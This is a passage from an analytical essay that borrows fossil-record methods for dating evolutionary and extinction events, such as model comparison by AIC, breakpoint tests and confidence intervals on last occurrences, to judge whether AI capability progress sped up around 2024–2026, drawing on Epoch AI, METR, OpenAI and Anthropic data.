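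If the newer and longer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress could produce a bend in the measured trend where the tests change. The two measures would then agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement would add little evidence. Epoch's model estimates how sharply each benchmark separates systems, which should remove much of this effect, but only if every benchmark follows the same kind of curve. The 2024 acceleration may well be real, and evaluators could test it by giving older and newer systems one fixed set of tasks, with a wide and even range of difficulty, and checking whether the bend remains.

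### Charts that show only records

Many charts of AI progress show only models that set a new record when they came out. This creates steps even when nothing is improving. Suppose that 20 models are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance. The first model sets a record automatically. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is

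1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

A chart of these records would show three or four steps with plateaus between them. There is an even chance that none of the last ten models sets a record, which would look like a slowdown after early progress. Because the line can never go down, the chart would also make the field appear to be advancing. Real attempts are less independent than the calculation assumes. M'Hamdi and Jeong report that Yin and Wang (2026) studied records on scientific and technical tasks and found that records became rarer as attempts went on, as the calculation predicts, but also that results depended on what had come before.

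The effect is too small to explain the overall rise in AI capability. If the typical error is 2 points, the best of 20 equally capable models will score about 3.7 points above their true level. On an index that rises by 12 points a year, that is less than four months of progress. Over three years, the true gain would be 36 points.

But chance can also produce steps in a frontier chart. Suppose a new model appears every month, each truly one point better than the last, and one of them scores 4 points too high. Most models over the next few months will fail to beat it, so the chart will show a plateau followed by a new step, although progress was steady. Releasing more models can also raise the frontier, since the best of 20 random scores is typically about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the best of five. Forecasters can guard against both problems by plotting every model, including those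 that set no record, and by retesting the best ones on new questions.

### Averages that hide a real jump

Longer time spans, smoother scores and larger samples all reduce the number of false jumps, but they can also hide real ones. If an index gains 12 points in one month and nothing before or after, its twelve-month moving average will rise one point a month for a year. M'Hamdi and Jeong note that a long-run growth rate is the same whether the total gain came in many small steps or one burst. In the fossil record, burrowing animals mix layers of sediment so that shells from different centuries lie side by side, and sparse fossils can make a sudden extinction look gradual.

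Averaging across tests has the same drawback. Suppose an index is the simple average of 40 benchmarks, and AI systems suddenly go from 5 to 95 percent on one of them. The index rises by only 2.25 points. If that benchmark measures the ability to break into computer networks, the change could matter far more than a 2.25-point rise on all 40. To detect such a jump, people have to look at the separate scores as well as the average.

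Bretz's flood shows how an average can hide an event. The water that Lake Missoula could have released in about two weeks would, if spread over fifty years, flow at about 1,600 cubic meters per second, roughly a fifth of the Columbia River's average flow today. Someone who knew only that average would have had no reason to doubt Flint's account of leisurely streams.

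## How to detect and date a change of regime

Forecasters who have allowed for gaps, unequal time spans and uneven units still have to decide whether any remaining bend in the data is noise or a regime change, meaning a lasting change in the process that produces the series. Paleontologists used to judge this by looking at charts, and they often disagreed about the same chart. In 1980 John Cisne and colleagues counted the tail rings of the trilobite *Flexicalymene* in rock spanning about two million years and concluded that the number had changed in a pulse. In 2001 Jeffrey Levinton cited the same series as an example of gradual change.

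In *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, the Smithsonian paleontologist Gene Hunt blames such disputes on verbal models. Nobody had defined "gradual" or "punctuated" precisely enough to say which measurements would count against either, so reviews reached incompatible conclusions.

From the late 1970s, some paleontologists used statistical tests in which they assumed that a trait had followed a random walk, and rejected this only if the trait had changed too far in one direction or too little. With the few samples most researchers had, the tests could rarely rule out a random walk even when it was wrong.

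### Comparing models

In 2006 Hunt, in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution*, proposed treating the rival descriptions as equals and asking which one best explains the data. Three models became standard:

- In directional change, a trait takes random steps whose average is above or below zero. The researcher estimates two quantities, the average step and how much the steps vary.
- In a random walk, the steps average zero, so the researcher estimates only how much they vary.
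- In stasis, each sample fluctuates independently around a fixed value. The researcher estimates that value and the size of the fluctuations.

The likelihood of a model is the probability of the observed data if that model is true. Suppose a trait takes ten steps and seven go up. If up and down are equally likely, the exact sequence observed has a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.0010. If each step has a 70 percent chance of going up, the probability is 0.7^7 × 0.3^3, or about 0.0022. The biased walk fits better, but the comparison is unfair because the researcher chose 70 percent to match the data.

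The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by charging a model for every quantity estimated from the data:

AIC = 2*K* − 2 ln *L*,

where *K* is the number of such quantities and *L* is the likelihood. Lower is better. In the example, the unbiased walk scores 13.9 and the biased one 14.2, so seven steps out of ten are too few to justify a bias. If nine steps had gone up, the biased walk would have won by 8.5 to 13.9. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges ln *n* per quantity instead of 2, where *n* is the number of observations. It is the stricter of the two once there are eight or more.

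Hunt applied AICc, a version of the AIC for small samples, to the disputed trilobite. The weights in the table are the scores converted into shares of support that add up to 1.

| Model of *Flexicalymene* | Quantities estimated | AICc | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasis, a jump, then stasis | 4 | 7.42 | 0.505 |
| Random walk | 1 | 8.01 | 0.375 |
| Directional change | 2 | 10.31 | 0.119 |
| Stasis throughout | 2 | 49.48 | 0.000 |

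The pulse that Cisne saw fits the fossils best, but a random walk fits almost as well. Levinton's steady trend fits less well but remains possible. The only firm conclusion is that the number of rings changed.

### What hundreds of fossil series show

Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted the three models to 251 series from 53 lineages, including mollusks, mammals and microscopic sea creatures. Directional change fitted best in only 5 percent of the series, a random walk in 49 percent and stasis in 46 percent. This is strong evidence against the idea that species usually change steadily in one direction. It is weaker evidence that directional change is rare, because, as Hunt noted, such change may be too brief to register in fossil samples. The data were also noisy, with sampling error accounting for an average of 44 percent of the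 variation within a series.

*Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) extended the comparison to 709 series and added models in which a trait jumps or switches from one mode to another. Directional change over the whole series fit best in 9 percent of cases, and uniform stasis in 38 percent. Including series that spent only part of their length in stasis raised the stasis figure to 63 percent. Switching models did especially well in series with many samples.

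Real switches may be common but detectable only in long series. But evolution is probably also more complicated than any of these models, and if so, every simple model will fail once a series is long enough. A switching model's better fit therefore doesn't prove that the trait had two regimes. Hunt and colleagues found that different traits in the same series often shifted at different times, so one trait can't reliably date a change in the whole animal.

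In short series, the AICc penalty can hide a real switch. With eight samples, the penalty is 21 points for a jump model with four estimated quantities and less than 3 for a random walk. With forty samples, the penalties are about 9 and 2. Many AI series are fairly short. METR's revised time-horizon data, for example, include only 11 models that set a record when they came out.

### When the tests go wrong

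In *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024) checked Hunt's tests on simulated evolution, where they knew the right answer. With only five samples, the tests always classified the evolution as a random walk, even when the trait had a strong directional trend. They needed more than 15 samples to identify stasis correctly.

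More samples did not always help. When the trait really followed a random walk, average support for the random walk model fell to about 60 percent with 200 samples. This is probably because a random walk is a special case of directional change, with an average step of zero, so the directional model always fits at least as well. Even if the two fit equally well, their AIC scores differ by only 2 points, so the random walk gets a weight of at most 73 percent, however many samples there are. In a long random walk, selecting by AIC will wrongly find a trend about 16 percent of the time. With 200 samples, selecting by BIC does so only about 2 percent of the time, but its larger penalty also makes it more likely to miss a small trend that is real.

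Hohmann and colleagues then simulated how rocks would preserve the simulated traits. A few very long gaps in the rocks distorted the record more than many short ones. Wrong dates can also create a false jump. In the 1980s Björn Malmgren and colleagues reported a burst of evolution lasting about 600,000 years in a lineage of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells. Norman MacLeod later redated the beds and found that sediment had built up slowly during that interval, which squeezed a lot of ordinary change into a thin layer. The burst disappeared with the new dates. Penalizing models for extra parameters could not have revealed this error, because the fault was in the dates.

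A test can also fail because it doesn't include the right model. Michael Bell and colleagues collected about 5,000 fossil sticklebacks from a lake bed with countable yearly layers. The fish lost much of their bony armor, and independent evidence pointed to natural selection as the cause, but numerous tests found no directional trend. Hunt and colleagues then tried a model in which selection pulls a trait toward a new optimum, quickly at first and more slowly as it gets close. This model outperformed random drift, with a weight above 0.99. The earlier tests were suited to detecting a constant push in one direction, but most of the change had come early. Hunt adds that in rock with a coarser time resolution, the same episode would look like a jump between two samples.

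Even the right model can be hard to fit. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) finds that researchers can often estimate a trait's average step from sparse fossils, but not how much its steps vary. With realistic measurement errors, the estimated variance often comes out negative, which is impossible, so researchers set it to zero. The fitted model then has the trait changing at a constant rate, and the estimate of that rate may be wrong. Similarly, AI forecasters who have a few noisy scores and attribute all the scatter to measurement error will treat a lucky run of releases as a steady trend and be too confident about where it leads.

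### Dating the end of a species

Detecting a change is often easier than dating it. In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that the last known fossil of a species almost certainly predates its extinction. The gap is longer for rare species, so a sudden extinction can look gradual. Suppose three species die out on the same day, and their fossils occur on average every half meter, every 3 meters and every 10 meters. Their last known fossils will typically lie about those distances below the extinction level, so the species will seem to have disappeared one after another.

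An incomplete fossil search can make an extinction look earlier than it was. When Peter Ward first searched the cliffs at Zumaya in Spain for ammonites, relatives of squid with coiled shells, they seemed to disappear about 10 meters below the level of the asteroid impact that ended the Cretaceous, suggesting that they had died out before the asteroid hit. Further searching along the same coast turned up ammonites just below the impact level.

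In 1989 David Strauss and Peter Sadler, who had also compiled the sedimentation rates, showed how to estimate the possible gap. If collectors have found a species at *H* levels in the rock, the upper limit of its true range lies, with confidence *C*, no further above the last find than

(1 − *C*)^(−1/(*H* − 1)) − 1

times the observed range. For ten levels and 95 percent confidence, this is 0.05^(−1/9) − 1, or about 40 percent. If the ten finds span 20 meters, the species may have lasted through another 8 meters of rock.

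The formula comes from the chance that all the finds would fall within the observed range if the species had lasted longer. If it lasted 40 percent longer, the nine finds above the lowest one all happened to fall in the lowest 72 percent of the rock between that find and the extinction. The chance of that is 0.72^9, or about 5 percent. The interval narrows quickly with more finds, from 111 percent of the observed range with five to 11 percent with thirty.

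The formula assumes that finds are independent and equally likely at every level until the extinction. If the species was becoming rarer, or the sea was getting too deep for it, the true gap between its last fossil and its extinction may be much longer than the formula allows. Overlapping intervals for several species show only that a single event could explain the fossils, not that the species died out together.

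In AI the problem is reversed, because outsiders learn of a new ability only when someone runs the right test on a released model. If a laboratory improves ten abilities at once, they may seem to arrive over many months. The Strauss–Sadler formula doesn't apply directly, since companies choose their release dates, but we can still take from it the general lesson that a handful of observations can date a change only roughly.

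### Searching for a breakpoint

Anyone who suspects a bend in a curve, such as the one in OpenAI's loss data, can compare the fit of a single line with that of two lines that meet or break at some date. The classic test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, measures how much the second line improves the fit relative to the noise. If only one quantity can change, such as the average level of a series, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5 percent of long series that have no break.

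That threshold is valid only if the researcher picks the date before looking at the data. In practice, people notice where a chart seems to bend and test that date, or have a computer try every date and keep the best. Even a series without a break will have some date at which two lines fit unusually well. If someone searches the middle 70 percent of a long series and still uses 3.84 as the threshold, they will get a false alarm about 40 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

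In 1993, Donald Andrews calculated how large the best result in such a search must be to count as evidence. For one changed quantity and the same search range, the threshold rises from 3.84 to nearly 9. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended the method to several breaks and showed how to calculate a margin of error for each date. These methods work best on long series, and the thresholds differ for data with a strong trend, such as most measures of AI.

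Forecasters with short series can instead simulate a thousand series that grow steadily, with the same release dates and amount of noise as the real one, and find the best breakpoint in each. If 200 of them bend as sharply as the real series, steady progress could easily have produced the real bend, but if only five do, a regime change becomes much more credible. The simulated noise has to behave like the real noise. If the real series follows a random walk, one large step shifts every later value, so a simulation with independent errors will produce too few false bends.

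### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to early data, using each to predict later scores, and comparing the errors. This helps guard against overfitting, because a curve that bends to follow noise usually predicts badly.

They used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- METR's 50 percent time horizons, on a logarithmic scale
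- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, which tests whether AI can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems in five attempts, without outside tools

They fitted eight curves to each. The slowest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once, at a date selected by computer, if the bend improved the BIC. The other five accelerated continuously. In order, they were a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

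For the Epoch index, the analysts fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. They then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each, until the series ended. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

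Three of the measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the continuously accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data could not show whether progress had moved to a new steady rate or was still speeding up. These possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

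On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. AI companies may have put less effort into this kind of task. The series also contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real bend. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. They also cover many of the same AI systems, so their results are not independent.

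To see how firm the rankings were, the analysts removed individual data points, or blocks of them, and checked whether a different curve ranked first. They call this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. It also can't fully correct for hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, so nobody could have fitted a line to them that June, and the analysts chose to separate these models from the others after seeing how well they performed. The forecasts test how well this division works, but not whether anyone would have thought of it in time.

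In later data that run into the summer of 2026, Epoch AI estimates the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4. A straight line through the ten non-reasoning models that set records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by about 6.4 points a year, or about 10.8 without GPT-4. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 121 to 130.

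Non-reasoning models gained very little on the index in the year after GPT-4, then improved quickly from early 2024, months before reasoning models appeared. That fits the earlier estimate of a bend in April 2024. The data therefore support a faster rate after 2024 more clearly than they support a September start date.

The jump itself was modest. On its release day, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the previous record. After subtracting the progress expected since that record, at 6 points a year, the jump equals somewhat less than a year of progress. AI Impacts would require a jump equal to ten years of progress to call it even a moderate discontinuity.

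### METR's changing estimates

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and reported that its main results did not seem especially sensitive to the choice of tasks, models or methods. METR also warned that a fit to data from 2024 and 2025 alone gave a shorter doubling time, and that recent trends might predict the future better.

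METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates in January 2026. METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It retested 14 of the 33 AI models. The table shows how the doubling time changed.

| Data used | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
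| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed the same partly because METR reused its earlier results for the oldest models instead of retesting them. The estimate for 2023 onward fell by about a fifth. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised trend measures a slightly different quantity.

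The starting year makes a larger difference than the new tasks. Time horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days. Someone who starts the trend line in 2024 because progress looks faster from then on has in effect searched for a breakpoint, and should account for that search when judging whether the trend changed.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how much the estimates for single models depend on the analysis. METR had been using a statistical setting that made its fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. Other reasonable choices made a larger difference, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours:

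- Curves of other shapes lowered recent horizons by up to 35 percent.
- Leaving out tasks that METR had published reduced the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came mostly from a few tasks on which the model did unusually well, and METR found no sign that it had memorized them.
- Allowing for errors in the estimated length of tasks lowered the figure by roughly 25 to 40 percent, though METR considers this correction very uncertain.

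When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its record. METR assumes that success declines with task length along an S-shaped curve, and failures on a few very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks, where there are few results to correct it.

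These errors matter most when measuring growth over a short period. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling. Over six months, a trend that doubles every 131 days produces only 1.4 doublings. If the latest estimate is off by one doubling, the apparent doubling time will be 76 days if the estimate is too high and about 470 days if it is too low. Errors that affect all models equally would cancel out, but METR found that most of its alternative choices mainly lowered the estimates for the strongest recent models. Such errors can make growth appear to accelerate at the end of the series, which is where people look for a new acceleration.

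### False alarms and late detection

Testing for a past change is easier than noticing one as it happens. METR raised the possibility of a faster trend in March 2025, about a year after the apparent bend. That September, METR researcher David Rein still gave seven months as the doubling time in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR published its revised figures in January 2026, and Epoch AI's test followed in April, two years after the apparent bend. Someone who announced a new regime in mid-2024 would have been right, but with only a few data points as evidence.

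Quality-control engineers have studied this problem since the 1950s. One of their standard methods, the cumulative sum, adds up how far each new result exceeds a reference level. Suppose an AI index normally gains 3 points a quarter, a faster regime would bring 6, and the typical error in each quarterly gain is 3 points. Every quarter, the observer subtracts a reference level of 4.5 from the measured gain and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it becomes negative. The observer raises the alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold.

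The table gives approximate results for four thresholds, if the errors are independent and follow a normal curve.

| Threshold | Average time until a false alarm | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 years | 8 months |
| 6 points | 10 years | 13 months |
| 9 points | 29 years | 19 months |
| 12 points | 84 years | 25 months |

A forecaster who wants to detect a doubled rate within eight months has to accept a false alarm about every three years. With four independent measures at the same threshold, false alarms would come about every nine months. A forecaster who accepts very few false alarms may take two years to detect the doubling, and by then a takeoff like the one in Davidson's model could be mostly over.

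Better measurement makes detection faster and false alarms rarer. If the typical error were 1.5 points instead of 3, an observer could detect the change in about eight months and expect a false alarm less than once in sixty years. When the error comes mainly from having too few tasks, halving it takes roughly four times as many. METR would need about 900 tasks, and it has measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

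## When the rate does change, what changed it?

Forecasters who have shown that a rate changed, and roughly when, still have to find out why. Paleontologists have known since the nineteenth century that many species disappeared at the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, including the ammonites and every dinosaur except the birds. They proposed many causes, such as a colder climate, falling seas and disease. But they could not use the fossils to decide between these causes, because most would have left much the same gap in the record.

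### Iridium, quartz and a crater

In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying a gorge near Gubbio, in Italy, where about a centimeter of clay separates Cretaceous limestone from the limestone above it. Most of the species of microscopic sea creatures found as fossils below the clay are missing above it. Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to form, and his father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is very scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. If meteorite dust falls at a steady rate, clay with more iridium took longer to form.

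The chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found about thirty times as much iridium in the clay as in the limestone around it. A steady fall of dust could not have delivered that much in any plausible length of time, so they had to drop the assumption of a constant rate. In 1980 they and their colleagues Luis and Walter Alvarez reported similar peaks from Denmark and New Zealand and concluded that an asteroid had hit the Earth.

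They estimated its size partly from the iridium. The Italian clay held about 8 billionths of a gram per square centimeter, which comes to roughly 40,000 metric tons over the Earth's surface. Meteorites contain about half a gram of iridium per ton, so this much iridium requires about 80 billion tons of rock. If only about a fifth of the asteroid's material spread around the world as dust, the asteroid was about seven kilometers wide. Together with other methods, this gave a diameter of 10 kilometers, give or take 4.

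A nearby exploding star could also have showered the Earth with iridium. But it would have produced plutonium-244 as well, and Asaro and Michel found none in the clay.

Volcanoes were harder to rule out. At about the same time, enormous eruptions covered much of western India with lava, which now forms the Deccan Traps. In 1983 researchers found iridium in particles from Kilauea, a volcano in Hawaii, so iridium alone was not enough to tell whether the source was volcanoes or an asteroid. The next year Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported that quartz grains from the boundary layer in Montana were crossed by several sets of microscopic parallel bands. Geologists knew such grains only from meteorite craters and nuclear test sites, where shock waves had passed through the rock. Supporters of the volcanic theory found deformed grains in volcanic ash too, but these generally lacked multiple crossing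 sets of bands.

An asteroid of that size should also have left a huge crater. The boundary layer was thickest around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, which suggested where to look. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified a buried structure about 180 kilometers wide at Chicxulub, on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Ten years earlier, Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, who were surveying for oil, had proposed that it was a crater, but few people working on the extinction had noticed. Melted rock from Chicxulub matches glass beads from the boundary layer in Haiti in composition and age.

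This evidence established the impact but did not rule out the volcanoes as the cause of the extinction, since they had begun erupting several hundred thousand years earlier. Geologists compared dates to separate the two effects. In 2020 Pincelli Hull and colleagues reported that the oceans had warmed by about 2 degrees Celsius, probably because of volcanic gas, and had cooled again before the asteroid struck. No mass extinction accompanied the warming, and the main extinction coincides with the impact layer. Researchers still disagree about when the largest eruptions took place, and some think the impact intensified the eruptions or that the eruptions slowed the recovery of life. The impact is still the best-supported cause of the extinction.

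Geologists made progress by asking what evidence each proposed cause would have left that the other proposed causes would not, and whether it happened at the right time. The same questions help with recent changes in the rate of AI progress.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

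The earlier rate gives a fall of 4 × 0.022, or 0.088, over four years, and the later rate gives a fall of 0.75 × 0.156, or 0.117, over nine months. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining improved more between February and November 2026 than in the preceding four years. If the figures are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next fragment of text rose by about 12 percent in those nine months and about 9 percent in the four years before.

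Some of the contrast may come from the measurements. OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published losses do not correct for this. Longer fragments are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress made around 2024 and made the earlier line too flat, but it would not explain a fall in 2026. Toby Ord worries that the curve's whole shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. Newer models may also have trained on more code resembling OpenAI's, which a second test on a different kind of text could reveal. The fit estimates four quantities, including the date of the break, from only 13 models, so the factor of seven is approximate.

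Scaling laws are another reason to look closely at the years before the break. If all the models follow one scaling law, the speed at which loss falls is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute, so making loss fall seven times as fast requires raising that factor to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, roughly the rate for the industry's largest training runs, it would have had to start growing more than ten-millionfold a year. If it had been growing by only 40 percent a year, elevenfold growth would be enough. So either a new method changed the scaling law, or OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled before 2026.

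The losses of individual models suggest that progress stalled. According to Mowshowitz, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore reach a lower loss well before the break, but it did not build its next models at that scale.

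### Two years of progress arriving at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, explains the break without any help from AI. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods and unused computing power accumulated. Around March 2026 came a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, another five or six months passed before the base model behind GPT-6.2. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

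Under this hypothesis, OpenAI was like someone measuring a river below a dam. The flow is low while the reservoir fills and enormous when the dam breaks, and you can't work out from either measurement how much water enters the reservoir each year.

A little arithmetic shows that a two-year delay is about the right size. Suppose that research and computing power normally lower OpenAI's loss by an amount *r* each year. If two of the four years before the break brought no visible progress, then the other two account for the whole fall:

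2*r* = 0.088, so *r* = 0.044.

After the break, OpenAI gained the two missing years as well as nine ordinary months:

2.75*r* = 0.117, so *r* = 0.043.

The two estimates agree more closely than such rough inputs justify, since the result depends on treating the earlier period as exactly four years. Still, ordinary progress that arrived late could produce the entire break. The calculation also implies that once OpenAI has used up the backlog, its loss should fall by only about 0.04 a year, little more than a quarter of the rate since February. The company's next model, which METR left out of its fit, has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so no slowdown has appeared yet.

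The rival explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research itself, but its main difficulty is timing. A model that OpenAI finished around March 2026 must have started training in late 2025 or so, using methods that researchers had developed even earlier. To cause a break that early, AI would have had to contribute a great deal to pretraining research during 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to help bring about a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, which also suggests that most of the effect is still to come. AI may well have contributed more to the models that came out later in 2026.

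### Anthropic's loss curve, and what loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time at both companies. The levels are not comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how each company divides it into fragments, but the dates of any bends are more useful. A delay only at OpenAI would not make Anthropic's curve bend in February 2026. If AI-driven research is the cause, each company's curve should bend some months after its own researchers began relying on capable AI.

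Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from its successes and failures at tasks such as coding. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model greatly without changing its loss. Lorica's example is GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

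That makes loss useful for separating causes, much as shocked quartz was. A speedup that comes only from reinforcement learning will appear in capability scores but not in loss. OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend in 2026, while the Epoch Capabilities Index does not. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If OpenAI's models were getting better at this while pretraining did not improve, their scores could have kept rising at a normal rate. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

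### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's capability scores broke from their trend. METR spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

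The published evidence for this comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the factor fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

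The date chosen for the break greatly affects the estimated speedup. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports two estimates that Anthropic made in spring 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The analysis also puts the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at about 8 points in two months, so the second estimate depended heavily on one unusually good model.

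Later models let us test whether Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refitted METR's data with a jump at that model and a change of slope, and found that progress after the jump was about 1.6 times as fast as before. So even if part of the gain was a one-time jump, Anthropic still seems to have sped up, but by less than a factor of two. dprkay suspects that the doubling is recent and that the factor was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

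METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

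Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one considered it the most important cause. Some public evidence therefore supports the estimate of a faster rate, but readers have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

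The cause also matters in practice. Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. An equal speedup from hiring or buying chips would not count. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

### More computing power for experiments

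METR ruled out training compute, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

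A company needs about 3.5 times as much labor to double progress through labor alone, because 2^(1/0.55) is about 3.5. If research compute also doubles, the company only needs to double its labor, and compute contributes 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. When Tadepalli allows for such an increase in compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it does not establish how much research compute Anthropic added beyond its earlier rate of growth. It also still allows AI an indirect role. If the company bought more chips for experiments because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, both explanations are partly right, and how much each explains depends on whether AI is credited with the extra chips.

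### Reasoning training at different dates

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI-driven research is needed to explain Anthropic's break. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger separates the Epoch index by company and finds that OpenAI's models alone account for the doubling of the index's growth rate in 2024. Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend that year and began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI led in the first period and Anthropic in the second, so each company's speedup looks like a speedup of the whole frontier.

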